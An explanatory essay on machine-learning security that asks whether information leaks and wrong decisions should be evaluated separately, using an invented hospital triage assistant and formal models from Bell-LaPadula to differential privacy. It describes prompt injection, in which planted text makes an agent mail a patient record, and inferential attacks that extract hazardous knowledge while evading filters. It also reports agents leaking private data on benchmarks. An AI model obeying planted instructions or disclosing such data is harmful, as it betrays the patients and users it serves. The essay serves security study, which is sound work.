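# Information leaks and wrong decisions in machine learning security, and whether to evaluate them separately

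## Leaks and wrong decisions as two kinds of failure

Machine learning security is the part of computer security that deals with attacks on systems that learn from data, such as spam filters, face recognition, medical classifiers and, more recently, assistants that run on language models. Language models learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Most attacks on these systems aim to cause either a leak or a wrong decision. In a leak, the attacker learns something about secret data, a model or another user's input that they could not have learned without the system. A wrong decision is an output or action that the attacker causes and that the system's owner or user would reject as incorrect or unauthorised.

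Anyone who tests the security of a machine learning system has to choose whether to evaluate leaks and wrong decisions together or separately. A single score for both can hide a bad result on one if the result on the other is good. Two separate tests can both miss an attack that uses one failure to cause the other.

### Three failures in one hospital

Suppose a hospital runs an AI assistant that reads patient records and incoming messages, and ranks the messages by urgency for nurses. Its developers trained it on several years of old messages, each paired with the sender's record and the urgency a nurse had assigned. The assistant shows a confidence between 0 and 1 beside each ranking. It can also send messages, for instance to confirm an appointment. The hospital and its figures are invented, but each kind of attack described below has counterparts in the research literature.

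An insurer has access to the assistant's scores. The assistant correctly marks a message with one patient's details as urgent, with a confidence of 0.99, but scores similar messages about people outside the training data nearer 0.85. The insurer correctly infers from the gap that this patient's record was in the training data. If the developers drew those records from the cancer clinic, the insurer has learned something about her health without seeing her file. Working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data is called membership inference. Deleting the records afterwards may not help. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes a medical company in much the same position, which could erase its copies of patient data after training and still be exposed because the model retains information about the patients.

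A man with a mild rash wants to see a doctor today, so he changes the wording of his message. A nurse would still read it as describing a mild rash, but the assistant ranks it above a message from a patient with chest pain. No secret has leaked, but the patient with chest pain has to wait. The man's message is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misjudges it. Lohn made one from a photograph of a university building. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence and the altered copy a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

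An outsider sends the hospital a message containing a hidden instruction for the assistant. The assistant follows the instruction as if it came from hospital staff and mails a patient's record to the outsider. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* describes a similar case, in which hidden text in an image gets a language model to delete user accounts. It lists protection against this as an integrity requirement, which places the case under wrong decisions. The hospital case is harder to classify because it involves both kinds of failure. The assistant took a wrong action, since nobody with the authority to release the record ordered its release, and that action caused a leak.

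### What an attacker can see and alter

Developers build a system of this kind in one stage and use it in another. In training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Write the model as $h_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input (here a message together with the sender's record) and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. In its simplest form, training looks for the parameters that make the total error on the training examples as small as possible:

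$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the urgency a nurse gave to message $x_i$, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the model's output gets further from the nurse's rating. In the later stage, inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model computes $h_\theta(x)$ for each new message.

The formula gives a rough idea of where both failures come from. Training lowers the loss on the particular records in the sum, so a model is often more confident on those records than on others like them, and the insurer exploits that extra confidence. The sum doesn't include messages that nobody has written yet. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, point out that the usual guarantees of learning theory concern only the average loss. A model can therefore do very well on a test set and still be far off on unusual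 inputs, which an attacker can look for.

How far an attacker gets depends on access. Papernot and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they have some inside information about the model or its training data, such as the parameters, and black-box if they have none and work from the model's inputs and outputs. At the training stage, an attacker may be able to read the data or change it. Changing the data or tampering with the training process is called poisoning. For example, someone who sent the hospital misleading mail for months before the developers collected their examples could distort what the model learned. None of this requires a break-in, because the man with the rash and the outsider need only the hospital's mail address, and the insurer needs only the scores.

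The kind of access an attacker has does not determine the kind of failure. People who tamper with training data mostly do so to cause wrong decisions, but Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker who controls some of the training examples may also use them to make the system reveal information about the rest. It is therefore safer to classify an attack by what the attacker achieves than by the technique.

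Computer security has long used three goals. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it, and leaks violate it. Integrity means that untrusted parties cannot control outputs or actions, and wrong decisions violate it. Availability means that the system stays usable. Papernot and colleagues apply all three to machine learning. They define an attack on confidentiality as one that tries to expose the model's structure, its parameters or the data behind it, such as patient data. They define an attack on integrity as one that induces outputs or behaviours of the attacker's choosing. Their definition of an integrity attack depends on what the attacker wants, whereas the definition of a wrong decision depends on what the owner or user would reject. The two definitions nearly always cover the same events, because few people attack a system to get the answer it would have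 given anyway.

The rest of the comparison leaves out availability, but some of the early literature separated it from integrity differently. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, treated a mail filter that lets spam through as an integrity failure and a filter that blocks legitimate mail as an availability failure. In the hospital, an attacker who pushes one patient's message to the bottom of the queue has caused a wrong decision, while an attacker who causes so many errors that the nurses switch the assistant off has attacked its availability.

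### Accurate and inaccurate

A leak is harmful because the information the attacker learns is accurate, while a wrong decision is harmful because the output is inaccurate or because nobody with the authority to order the action did so.

Greater accuracy makes the insurer's conclusion more damaging but the ranking less so. One way to check this is to reverse the facts in each case. If the patient's record had never been in the training data, the insurer's conclusion would be false and the hospital would have revealed nothing. The false belief might still harm her, as any rumour might. If the man's rash had been an emergency, ranking it first would have been right, and the patient with chest pain would have no complaint against the assistant.

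"Accurate" here describes what the attacker learns, which may differ from the system's output. The assistant ranked the patient's message correctly, but the insurer wanted only the confidence score beside the ranking. If the ranking had been wrong and the score just as informative, the leak would have been the same. A system can therefore leak information while making only correct decisions, or make wrong decisions without leaking anything.

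The formal model of attack in Huang and colleagues' paper illustrates the same point. They describe a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm, the attacker chooses ways to corrupt the training data and the later inputs, the algorithm learns from the corrupted data, and an evaluator compares each prediction $f(x)$ with the true label $y$. The attacker does well when predictions and labels disagree. An attacker who obtained a list of the hospital's patients without changing any predictions would score nothing. The evaluator would need to compare the attacker's beliefs with the records to count that attack, and the game has no step for that.

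Mailing the record was both a leak and a wrong decision. It caused harm because the record was accurate and sending it was unauthorised. A made-up record would have betrayed no one, and mailing the real one at the patient's request would have been good service. Anyone arguing for separate evaluations has to explain how to handle such cases.

### From military secrecy to machine learning

The goals are much older than their use in machine learning, and so is the question of how alike they are. An early formal treatment of secrecy in computers came from MITRE, an American research organisation, where Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out to model security "in the usual military and governmental senses". They defined a security compromise as unauthorised access to information. Each subject (a running program that stands in for a user) has a clearance and a set of need-to-know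 categories, and each object (a file, say) has a classification and categories of its own. With $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the levels of subject and object, and $f_3$ and $f_4$ for their categories, a subject $S$ may have access to an object $O$ only if

$$f_1(S) \geq f_2(O) \quad \text{and} \quad f_3(S) \supseteq f_4(O).$$

Nobody may read files above their clearance or unrelated to their work. Later versions of the model also forbid writing to a lower classification level, so that a program with access to secret files cannot copy their contents into a public one.

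Bell and LaPadula wanted certainty from their 1973 security model and ruled out approximate or probabilistic answers. Their model therefore doesn't cover the hospital case, in which the insurer obtained a shift in probability without ever having access to a record. The insurer broke no rule about who may open which file. The hospital could classify its machine learning model as secret because it derives from secret records, but then every ranking shown to a reader with a lower clearance would break the rule against writing down, and the assistant could give such readers no answers at all.

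In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules to protect integrity. Bell and LaPadula's rules kept secrets from flowing down to people who should not see them, while Biba's kept unreliable data from flowing up into places where people rely on it. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own level or write to data of higher integrity. The mathematics is the same with the inequality flipped, but a workable system needs two labels for each piece of data, one for who may see it and another for how far to trust it. If a system gave each file one level and applied both sets of rules to it, the secrecy rules would let a program read only at or below its own level and the integrity rules only at or above it, so the program could read only at exactly its own level. The same goes for writing. Separate labels also allow for data such as a letter from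 a stranger in the hospital's incoming mail, which may be highly confidential and wholly untrustworthy.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney went further in 1987. They argued that the resemblance was misleading, at least for business, because commercial integrity needs different mechanisms from military secrecy. Companies worry mainly about fraud and error in their books, and levels do little to stop a clerk who is allowed to use the ledger from entering a false payment. Clark and Wilson proposed two other safeguards. Users may change important data only through approved procedures that keep it consistent, so that every payment has a matching order and delivery. The company also divides each sensitive job among several people, so that whoever places an order cannot also confirm that the goods arrived. Unlike rules about who may see the data, these safeguards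 are meant to ensure that changes are proper, which depends on what the data means.

Their paper prompted a three-day workshop that October at Bentley College in Massachusetts. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the meeting laid a foundation for further progress in defining a model of integrity. Specialists were still working towards a precise definition of integrity fourteen years after Bell and LaPadula had given one for secrecy.

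In machine learning the order was reversed, and wrong decisions came first. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) brought the security goals into the field by classifying attacks on learning systems, using as its example a program that watches a network for intruders. It sorted attacks by whether the attacker influences training, how specific the target is, and which security goal the attack violates. Its table includes only integrity and availability as goals, not confidentiality, although the paper mentions in passing that an attacker might get a learner to report on its internal state, and that knowledge of the learner's decision boundary (the line between inputs it accepts and inputs it rejects) might reveal confidential information about the training set.

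The imbalance also appears in what they could prove. Barreno and colleagues analysed a simple detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its past data and raises an alarm at anything outside. The detector retrains on whatever it has accepted, so an attacker can drag the sphere along by feeding it points that it will just accept. If the detector starts with $N$ honest data points and the attacker wants to move the centre by $D$ times the radius, the number of attack points $M$ must satisfy

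$$M \geq N\,(e^{D} - 1).$$

With 1,000 honest points, a shift of one radius takes at least 1,719 attack points and a shift of two radii at least 6,390. The detector is a toy, as its designers said, and the calculation assumes an attacker who knows everything about it and supplies all the new data. It still gives a definite minimum number of attack points for causing a wrong decision. On leaks, the same paper has only an open question, whether anyone can bound how much information a learner gives away. That question was also largely about decisions, because such a bound would limit how well an attacker could reconstruct the learner's current state, and knowing that state helps an attacker evade the learner.

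The longer classification that Barreno and colleagues published in 2010 distinguished at least eight classes of attack, none of which was a leak. A year later, Huang and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, added privacy as a type of security violation alongside integrity and availability. They noted that the earlier scheme had not captured privacy violations, called them "qualitatively different" from the other two types, and put them in a separate section. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a broadly similar division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

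## Three views on whether to evaluate them separately

NIST's taxonomy lists leaks and wrong decisions under different headings, but a single evaluation could still cover both. Researchers who accept the division hold three views on testing. Some want separate evaluations, because obtaining information and causing a wrong decision are different ways for an attacker to succeed. Others regard a leak as one more output that the system should not have produced, so they think a single test of outputs covers everything. A third group, mostly designers of assistants that act on a user's behalf, defines a property for each but checks both together on the complete system.

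Hardly any of them address the question explicitly. Their positions follow from how they define an attacker's success, so most of the argument is about definitions.

### Separate scores for learning and causing

Papernot and colleagues added privacy to the three classical goals and grouped the four into pairs. They describe the members of each pair as closely related "in goal and method". Attacks on confidentiality and privacy both extract information, while attacks on integrity and availability both act on the model's outputs, often by the same means. For example, an altered image can violate integrity by making a self-driving car misread a sign and accelerate, or violate availability by making the car stop and block a motorway.

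They take the same approach in their survey of attacks on deployed models. They sort integrity attacks by whether the attacker wants any error or one particular error, and privacy attacks by whether the attacker obtains knowledge that a person's data was in the training set, the training data itself or a copy of the model. The difference is larger at the training stage, where they discuss poisoning at length but give secrecy a single paragraph, because exposure at that stage depends on who can get into the computers that hold the data, whether or not anyone uses machine learning. The exception is poisoning that aims at a leak, which Huang and colleagues had already described. A hospital that followed this scheme would ask machine learning specialists to check its training data for tampering, and would leave the secrecy of the same data to whoever audits its servers.

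Developers also have a measure of integrity that they compute anyway. Papernot and colleagues observe that most performance metrics, accuracy among them, concern integrity. They cite a result by Kearns and colleagues that puts poisoning on the same scale. If an attacker can alter a share $\beta$ of the training examples, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$ unless

$$\beta \leq \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

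A developer who will tolerate a 10 percent error can therefore let an attacker control at most about 9 percent of the data. Copying the training data without altering it does not change the error, so an accuracy test will never detect the theft.

Eight years later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) turned the separation into two formal definitions in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They write about language models that help people acquire dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons, but they draw a parallel with privacy and name membership inference and model copying as earlier attacks of the same type.

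What they call a security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. For each input $q$ there is a set $T_q$ of forbidden outputs, and an output $a$ scores

$$s(q,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \in T_q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model is secure only if the score is 0 for every input and every output. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the attacker and defender can both check directly whether an output belongs to the set. One of their examples is prompt injection, where the tester checks whether the model carried out the planted task. The other is jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse.

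An inferential adversary wants to know something. This attacker starts with a question and some belief about the answer, sends the model a number of queries, and succeeds to the extent that belief in the true but forbidden answer has risen. For a question with one correct answer, the measure is

$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \,\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}},$$

where the two probabilities are the attacker's belief in that answer before and after the queries. Suppose the insurer in the hospital example begins with a belief of 0.1 that the patient's record was in the training data and ends with 0.9. In natural logarithms the leakage is $0.9 \times \ln 9$, or about 1.98. If the belief had risen from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage would be $0.009 \times \ln 9$, or about 0.02. Belief grows ninefold in both cases, and the logarithm alone would give 2.20 for each. Glukhov and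 colleagues multiply by the final belief because an attacker who still thinks the truth very unlikely has gained little that is of use.

The measure counts only what the system added to the attacker's existing belief. If an attacker goes from 90 to 99 percent sure of the truth, the score is just 0.09. If the attacker's belief in the truth falls from 50 to 10 percent, the score is negative, about −0.16, which fits the earlier point that a leak does harm because the information is accurate. When a question has several forbidden answers, the measure adds up the scores for all of them and leaves out any increase in belief in permitted answers.

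Glukhov and colleagues chose a measure of belief because answers can be harmless one by one and revealing in combination. They point to past releases of anonymised data, in which publishers removed names but other people still identified individuals by combining the remaining details. In a test on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, an inferential attack extracted more information on average than a conventional jailbreak and set off fewer safety filters. A model that never produces a forbidden output, and so fully meets the first definition, can therefore still leak information.

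The defence they propose is also unlike a defence against forbidden outputs. They put a cap on the expected leakage, and in their simplest mechanism the system gives its real answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns a blank, where

$$t = \min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{L_{\max}},\, 1\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the leakage the provider will accept per question and $L_{\max}$ is the most leakage that any one question could be expected to yield. If the most revealing question would yield 1.98 and the provider accepts 0.2, the system can answer only about one time in ten. If the attacker can ask ten questions and the provider wants to keep the same total, the allowance drops to 0.02 per question and the system can answer only about one time in a hundred. (The allowances add up this simply only under certain conditions, such as when the answers are independent given what the attacker already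 believes.) Honest users get the same blanks, so the system becomes less useful to them by the same proportion. No hospital would run its assistant like this, but the example shows how much less useful a guarantee against inference can make a system.

The distinction between the two adversaries does not exactly match the distinction between wrong decisions and leaks. When the assistant mailed a patient's record to an outsider, the result was a leak, but a tester could have scored the attack yes or no by checking the outbox. The definitions therefore make a stronger case for separately scoring what attackers infer than for separately scoring secrets that appear openly in an output. The measure also requires a number for the attacker's beliefs. In the experiment, the attacker was a language model, so Glukhov and colleagues could read its beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to each answer.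 Nobody can do that with an insurer, so a hospital would have to test with a simulated attacker and hope that real ones are no better informed.

### One predicate for every failure

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue for a single definition in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They focus mainly on agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending mail or running code. Designers have proposed many ways to restrict agents, but Villa and colleagues find the proposals hard to compare because they have no common formal basis. Cryptographers solved a similar problem by defining security as a game. They specify what the attacker may do and what counts as winning, then try to prove that no attacker with realistic computing power wins noticeably more often than the baseline.

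For AI systems, Villa and colleagues define winning through a predicate, a function that returns true or false:

$$\phi(\text{prompt},\, \text{context},\, \text{result}).$$

The prompt is what the user typed. The context is whatever else the system passes to the model, such as the developer's instructions, retrieved documents and the output of other programs. The predicate is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. Harmlessness here includes privacy, so a result that reveals a secret makes the predicate false, just as a wrong answer does.

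The game then runs as follows.

1. The developers collect data and train a model, in one or more rounds. The rules may allow the attacker to look at the model or to change the data in particular rounds.
2. If the rules allow, the attacker tries out the finished model by sending it queries.
3. The attacker chooses a prompt and, where the rules allow, a context as well.
4. The model computes a result, and the attacker wins if $\phi$ is false.

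A further condition excludes trivial wins. An attacker who controls all the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask whether elephants can fly, which would prove nothing about the design. Models also make mistakes without any help, so the attacker gets credit only for extra ones. If the system gives a valid result with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it, the attacker's advantage is

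$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1-p).$$

Suppose the hospital's assistant is wrong on 5 percent of ordinary messages and an attacker can make it fail 30 percent of the time. The attacker's advantage is $0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25$. The system counts as secure if no feasible attacker has an advantage above some small $\epsilon$.

A tester who plays this game does not need to decide what type of failure has occurred. The man with the rash wins by choosing a prompt that gets him a false ranking, and the outsider wins by planting text in the context that gets a record mailed out. Even specialists find it awkward to sort such cases by goal. A table in Villa and colleagues' survey of attacks lists confidentiality as the goal of prompt injection, but the survey's text describes the group of attacks that includes prompt injection as violating integrity.

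They argue that leaks need no test of their own by considering how a developer might protect a secret. The developer could treat confidential data differently during training, remove it beforehand, or add a condition to $\phi$ so that no valid result contains it. Each option requires someone to identify which information is confidential, which is itself a classification problem with right and wrong answers and its own predicate. They conclude that all confidentiality problems "reduce to" making sure that prompt, context and result satisfy $\phi$.

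They reject the alternative of treating every training record as a secret and support this with a proof. The proof uses a different game, a standard formal version of membership inference. The attacker prepares two versions of a training set that differ in one record. The developers toss a coin to choose which version to train on, and the attacker has to guess their choice from the model. Protection is good if the attacker guesses right with probability at most $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$.

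Now take a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs from $n$ labelled pictures. Swap the labels one picture at a time and train a new model after each swap. Two successive models differ by one training record, so the chance that the model gives a new picture its original label can change by at most $2\epsilon$ from one model to the next. After $n$ swaps every label is reversed, and the chance has changed by at most $2n\epsilon$ in total. A useful model has to follow its labels, however. If the first model is right with probability $p$, it gives the original label with probability $p$, while the last model, which learned from reversed labels, should give it with probability $1-p$. The difference between the two, $2p-1$, cannot exceed $2n\epsilon$, and so

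$$p \leq \tfrac12 + n\epsilon.$$

The proof assumes that training works equally well no matter which animal has which name. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, as cryptographers usually require, the classifier can do little better than a coin toss.

The bound is less damaging with other values of $\epsilon$. With 10,000 pictures and an $\epsilon$ of one in a million, accuracy cannot exceed 51 percent. With an $\epsilon$ of one in ten thousand, the attacker still guesses right at most 50.01 percent of the time, but the bound on accuracy is 150 percent, which restricts nothing. Villa and colleagues say that existing approaches to the confidentiality of training data fundamentally conflict with usefulness. The proof rules out secrecy as strong as people expect from a cipher, but it allows weaker guarantees of the kind that differential privacy provides by limiting how much any one record can change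 what an observer sees. Independently of the proof, they recommend keeping private data out of training or letting only authorised people use a model trained on it, and the second measure would have stopped the insurer.

A developer can use more than one safeguard to satisfy a single predicate. If $\phi$ is true only when two conditions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ both hold, one model can propose results that meet $\phi_2$ and another can accept or reject them according to $\phi_1$. If the parts work with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ when nobody attacks, the combination works with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, which is 0.90 for two parts at 0.95. Villa and colleagues prove a similar bound for the attacker's advantage. A failure on either condition counts as a failure of the whole, which answers part of the worry that a single score hides bad results. But unless the hospital also kept the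 results for each condition, it could not tell from an advantage of 0.25 whether its patients' secrets or its rankings were at risk.

A larger difficulty is that nobody can run the test as written. Villa and colleagues say the predicate is "not implementable", because correctness and usefulness depend on facts and judgments that no program has. Their definition is meant for use in proofs. Anyone measuring an actual system has to replace $\phi$ with a substitute, such as a search for certain words in the result or another model's verdict. A substitute that detects false rankings well may be poor at detecting secrets.

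### Disclosure as a decision

A theory of privacy older than language models leads to a similar position. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, ties privacy to the norms of particular settings. People who gather or pass on information respect privacy if what they do is appropriate to the setting and follows its norms of distribution. ("Integrity" here means that a setting's norms remain intact. It is unrelated to the security goal of the same name.) Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example that in a medical setting it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary. The norms need not be new or written for computers. Nissenbaum (2007) cites the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as examples.

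Later work describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which the sender shares it. *The Claws in Plain Sight*, a 2026 paper on agents that use outside software, applies this scheme and concludes that permission to see information does not include permission to send it elsewhere. A customer's postal address belongs in a delivery order but not in a request for product support, even though the agent has the address in both cases.

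On this account, a leak by an agent is a wrong decision about where information should go. A hospital's assistant does its job if it sends a patient's record to her cardiologist, but leaks the record if it sends it to her insurer, even though only the recipient has changed. A rule that marks the record as either secret or public would forbid both actions or allow both. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, makes this objection to treating secrecy as a yes-or-no property of information. For example, its agents have to choose what to include when a user asks for the office supplies list and the shopping list on the screen also has private items.

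Tests built on the theory find that models often choose badly. According to *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39 percent of the time on an early benchmark called ConfAIde. The same review says that agents tested on another benchmark, PrivacyLens, leaked substantially even when their instructions emphasised privacy. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) gave one language model private information and had another try to obtain it in conversation. The models holding the information shared it with the rightful recipients when they needed it, but also with others who had no right to it.

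Some evidence suggests that better decisions reduce leaks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a method in which an agent, before acting, considers who will receive information and what they could infer from it. The method cut privacy failures at individual steps by 53 to 80 percent, but it also made agents less useful, to a degree that varied by model. One would expect this reduction if these leaks are errors of judgment.

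However, the results in *Capable but Careless* also support the case for separate scores. Among agents that completed their tasks about equally well, leakage differed by more than 80 percentage points. A company that chose an agent for its competence would have learned almost nothing about how much it leaks. Disclosure may well be a decision, but these figures suggest that testers have to score it separately from other decisions to see how well an agent makes it.

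The theory is also hard to apply to data that people don't recognise as information. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, raises the case of bare GPS coordinates, which appear to have no meaning and so aren't covered by the theory's norms. The confidence score that the insurer used is similar. No norm of medical practice covers the difference between 0.99 and 0.85, and a nurse who saw both numbers would not think that anyone had disclosed a diagnosis. *Loyal Agents* separately objects that contextual norms don't account for a recipient whose interests oppose the user's and who actively probes for anything to exploit.

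### Two properties, tested on the whole system

Some agent designers define the two properties separately because neither is enough alone. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft explain why in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They label data by who may see it and whether it comes from a trusted source, and check those labels before the agent acts.

With only a confidentiality rule, the hospital's assistant could send a record only to people with a right to read it. The outsider would not have received the record, but the hidden instruction could still have made the assistant do other things, such as cancel appointments or send the record to a doctor who had no use for it. Costa and colleagues say that such a rule limits the effect of an attack without preventing it. With only an integrity rule, the assistant could take important actions only if nothing untrusted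 had influenced them. That would have blocked the hidden instruction, but the assistant could still have sent the record to anyone during a conversation that involved only trusted material. Costa and colleagues note that a designer who relies on this rule assumes that any such disclosure is intentional. This assumption can fail because language models sometimes misread what a user wants even when all the data is trustworthy. With both rules, the assistant can send a record only if the recipient may read it and nobody untrusted influenced the decision.

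Information leaks and wrong decisions also need separate definitions because the labels used to track them combine in opposite ways. If an assistant merges two documents, only people allowed to read both can read the result, but anyone who could have written either could have influenced it.

The reason for testing the whole system is that the model is only one part of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers from Google, several American universities and other organisations, proposes that designers treat the model as untrusted and enforce their rules in the software around it. Suppose the assistant's language model falls for the hidden instruction and asks to mail the record, but the mail program refuses. The paper's definition does not count this as a security violation, although a test of the model alone would record a successful attack. The policy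 the mail program enforces covers both actions and flows of information, and applies whether the cause is an attacker, an error by the model or a goal the model should not have.

The paper also reviews eleven attacks on real agents and marks which security principles each one violated. All eleven violated secure information flow and at least one other principle, such as giving a program no more permissions than it needs. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate their principles, so the count is weak evidence of how common such combinations are. The cases do show that the combinations occur in products from several companies, and that a tester who checked only one principle would have had an incomplete account of every case.

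This kind of joint testing has limits that matter to the insurer. Costa and colleagues treat the language model itself as public, so their guarantees don't cover anything it memorised from its training data. They also acknowledge that someone who can watch an agent's actions and their order may infer a limited amount of information from them. To prevent this, a stricter rule would have to forbid nearly every visible action after the agent had read anything secret. Bell and LaPadula's rules had much the same drawback.

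### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can recognise a leak from a single output. The insurer sent the assistant a normal message and received a correct ranking with an accurate confidence score. Villa and colleagues hold that all confidentiality problems reduce to a predicate on prompt, context and result. If so, some predicate must be false for that exchange, but it is hard to say what in the exchange would make it false. The measure that Glukhov and colleagues propose would detect the leak, because it compares the insurer's beliefs before and after the exchange.

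Measurement is another point of dispute. Testers can report both wrong decisions and openly visible leaks, such as a record in an outbox, as a share of attempts. But a leakage of 1.98 is an amount rather than a share. To fit it into a single pass-or-fail test, someone has to choose a threshold and so decide how much an insurer may learn about a patient. Supporters of separate evaluation would rather report the amount and let the hospital judge it.

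The three views also lead to different expectations about defences. On Glukhov and colleagues' account, a system's success in blocking forbidden outputs is no evidence that it limits what people can infer. Villa and colleagues expect a filter that enforces the right predicate to protect against everything the predicate covers. Costa and colleagues expect a rule for one property to leave the other exposed, so they enforce both. Experiments can help decide between these views. A defence that reduced both leaks and wrong decisions would weaken the case for separate tests, while one that reduced leaks but caused more wrong decisions would strengthen it.

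Finally, they differ on how to treat the outsider's letter, in which a wrong action caused a leak. Two separate evaluations would detect that attack only if one of them happened to cover the whole path from the incoming letter to the outgoing message, which a joint test of the whole system would cover by design. How much this counts against separate evaluation depends on how many attacks work this way. It matters a great deal for an assistant that reads strangers' mail and can send records, and much less for a classifier that only ranks messages.

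## Whether a leak can be recognised from a single output

The insurer's evidence was one correct ranking with a confidence of 0.99, and nothing in that answer is confidential. To find out whether it leaked anything, the hospital would have to retrain the assistant without the patient's record and send it the same message. If the retrained model gives a confidence of about 0.85, her record raised the score and the insurer's inference was sound. If it also gives 0.99, perhaps because anyone would call her message urgent, the score revealed nothing about her record. The original answer is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from that answer alone whether it leaked anything.

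This matters for Villa and colleagues' claim that a predicate on prompt, context and result can cover confidentiality as well as integrity. Computer scientists worked out the general form of the comparison decades earlier, for ordinary multi-user computers.

### Noninterference

Bell and LaPadula's rules state who may open which file. A set of lecture slides, Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, points out that such rules describe ways to prevent illegal flows of information without defining what it means for there to be none. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied a definition. They treat a system as a machine that takes commands from its users, changes its state and shows each user some output. Take any sequence of commands $w$, and let $P_G(w)$ be the same sequence after deleting every command from a group of users $G$.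 The group does not interfere with a user $u$ if

$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u\big(P_G(w)\big) \quad \text{for every } w,$$

where $\text{out}_u$ is what $u$ sees at the end. Suppose doctors enter diagnoses and the receptionist's screen always looks just as it would if they had entered none. Then she can learn nothing about the diagnoses from her screen by any route, including routes that an access rule might overlook, such as a count of free beds on the cancer ward.

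The definition is so strict that rejecting a wrong password counts as interference, because it reveals that the password is something else. A model that has learned anything from its training records cannot meet this condition. If deleting a record never changed any output, the hospital could delete every record, one by one, and still have the same assistant. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside the problem of people inferring forbidden information from information they are allowed to have, which is what the insurer does.

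### Why one run is not enough

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why nobody can check noninterference one run at a time. Some security policies, such as access control or a ban on writing to the network after reading from a file, apply to each run of a system separately, so a single offending run proves a violation. Noninterference requires that for every run, the system has another run without the secret commands that looks the same to the observer. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of a system's runs a hyperproperty.

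One of their examples shows how much a test of single runs can miss. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nobody can predict which of the three it will choose. An observer who sees a 1 cannot be certain that the bit is 1, because the system can output 1 whatever the bit is. If the first two options are removed, the system always outputs the bit and so leaks it completely, yet the original system could have produced any of its runs. Any test that judges runs one at a time and passes the original must therefore also pass the leaky version. A test that rejected every run in which the output equals the bit would catch the leaky version, but it would also fail the original.

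Villa and colleagues' predicate also cannot accept a score of 0.99 from a safe model and reject the same score, for the same message, from a leaky one. It could stop the insurer by treating every confidence score as invalid, but the hospital would then lose the scores even from a model that leaks nothing.

A predicate that examines more than one run can recognise some leaks that a single output does not reveal. For some versions of noninterference, two runs that look the same to the observer at first and then differ are enough to prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider show that a tester can turn such a condition into an ordinary single-run one by running two copies of the system side by side and treating the pair as one system. A single predicate can then still cover both these leaks and wrong decisions, but the tester needs a second copy of the system.

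Two runs are not always enough either. If a system splits a secret into $k$ shares and must never output all of them across its runs, a tester needs up to $k$ runs to prove a violation. For some policies on unpredictable systems, no finite number of runs can prove a violation, because an unseen run might supply the missing match. The standard logics for verifying programs are limited in a related way because they can refer to only one path of a computation at a time. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) proposed two logics that can refer to several paths at once.

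Goals other than secrecy can also depend on many runs taken together. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on the average response time over all runs, which concerns availability. One slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. A model's average accuracy works the same way. Every rule about information flow that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty that cannot be defined in terms of single runs. They don't claim this is true of all such rules, because there is no universally accepted definition of them from which to prove it.

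### Differential privacy

The example with the secret bit concerns which outputs are possible, whereas the insurer works with likelihoods. Training is also partly random, so the same records can produce different models. Differential privacy therefore compares probabilities. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let $M(D)$ be what an observer sees after training on $D$. The training method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible observations,

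$$P[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

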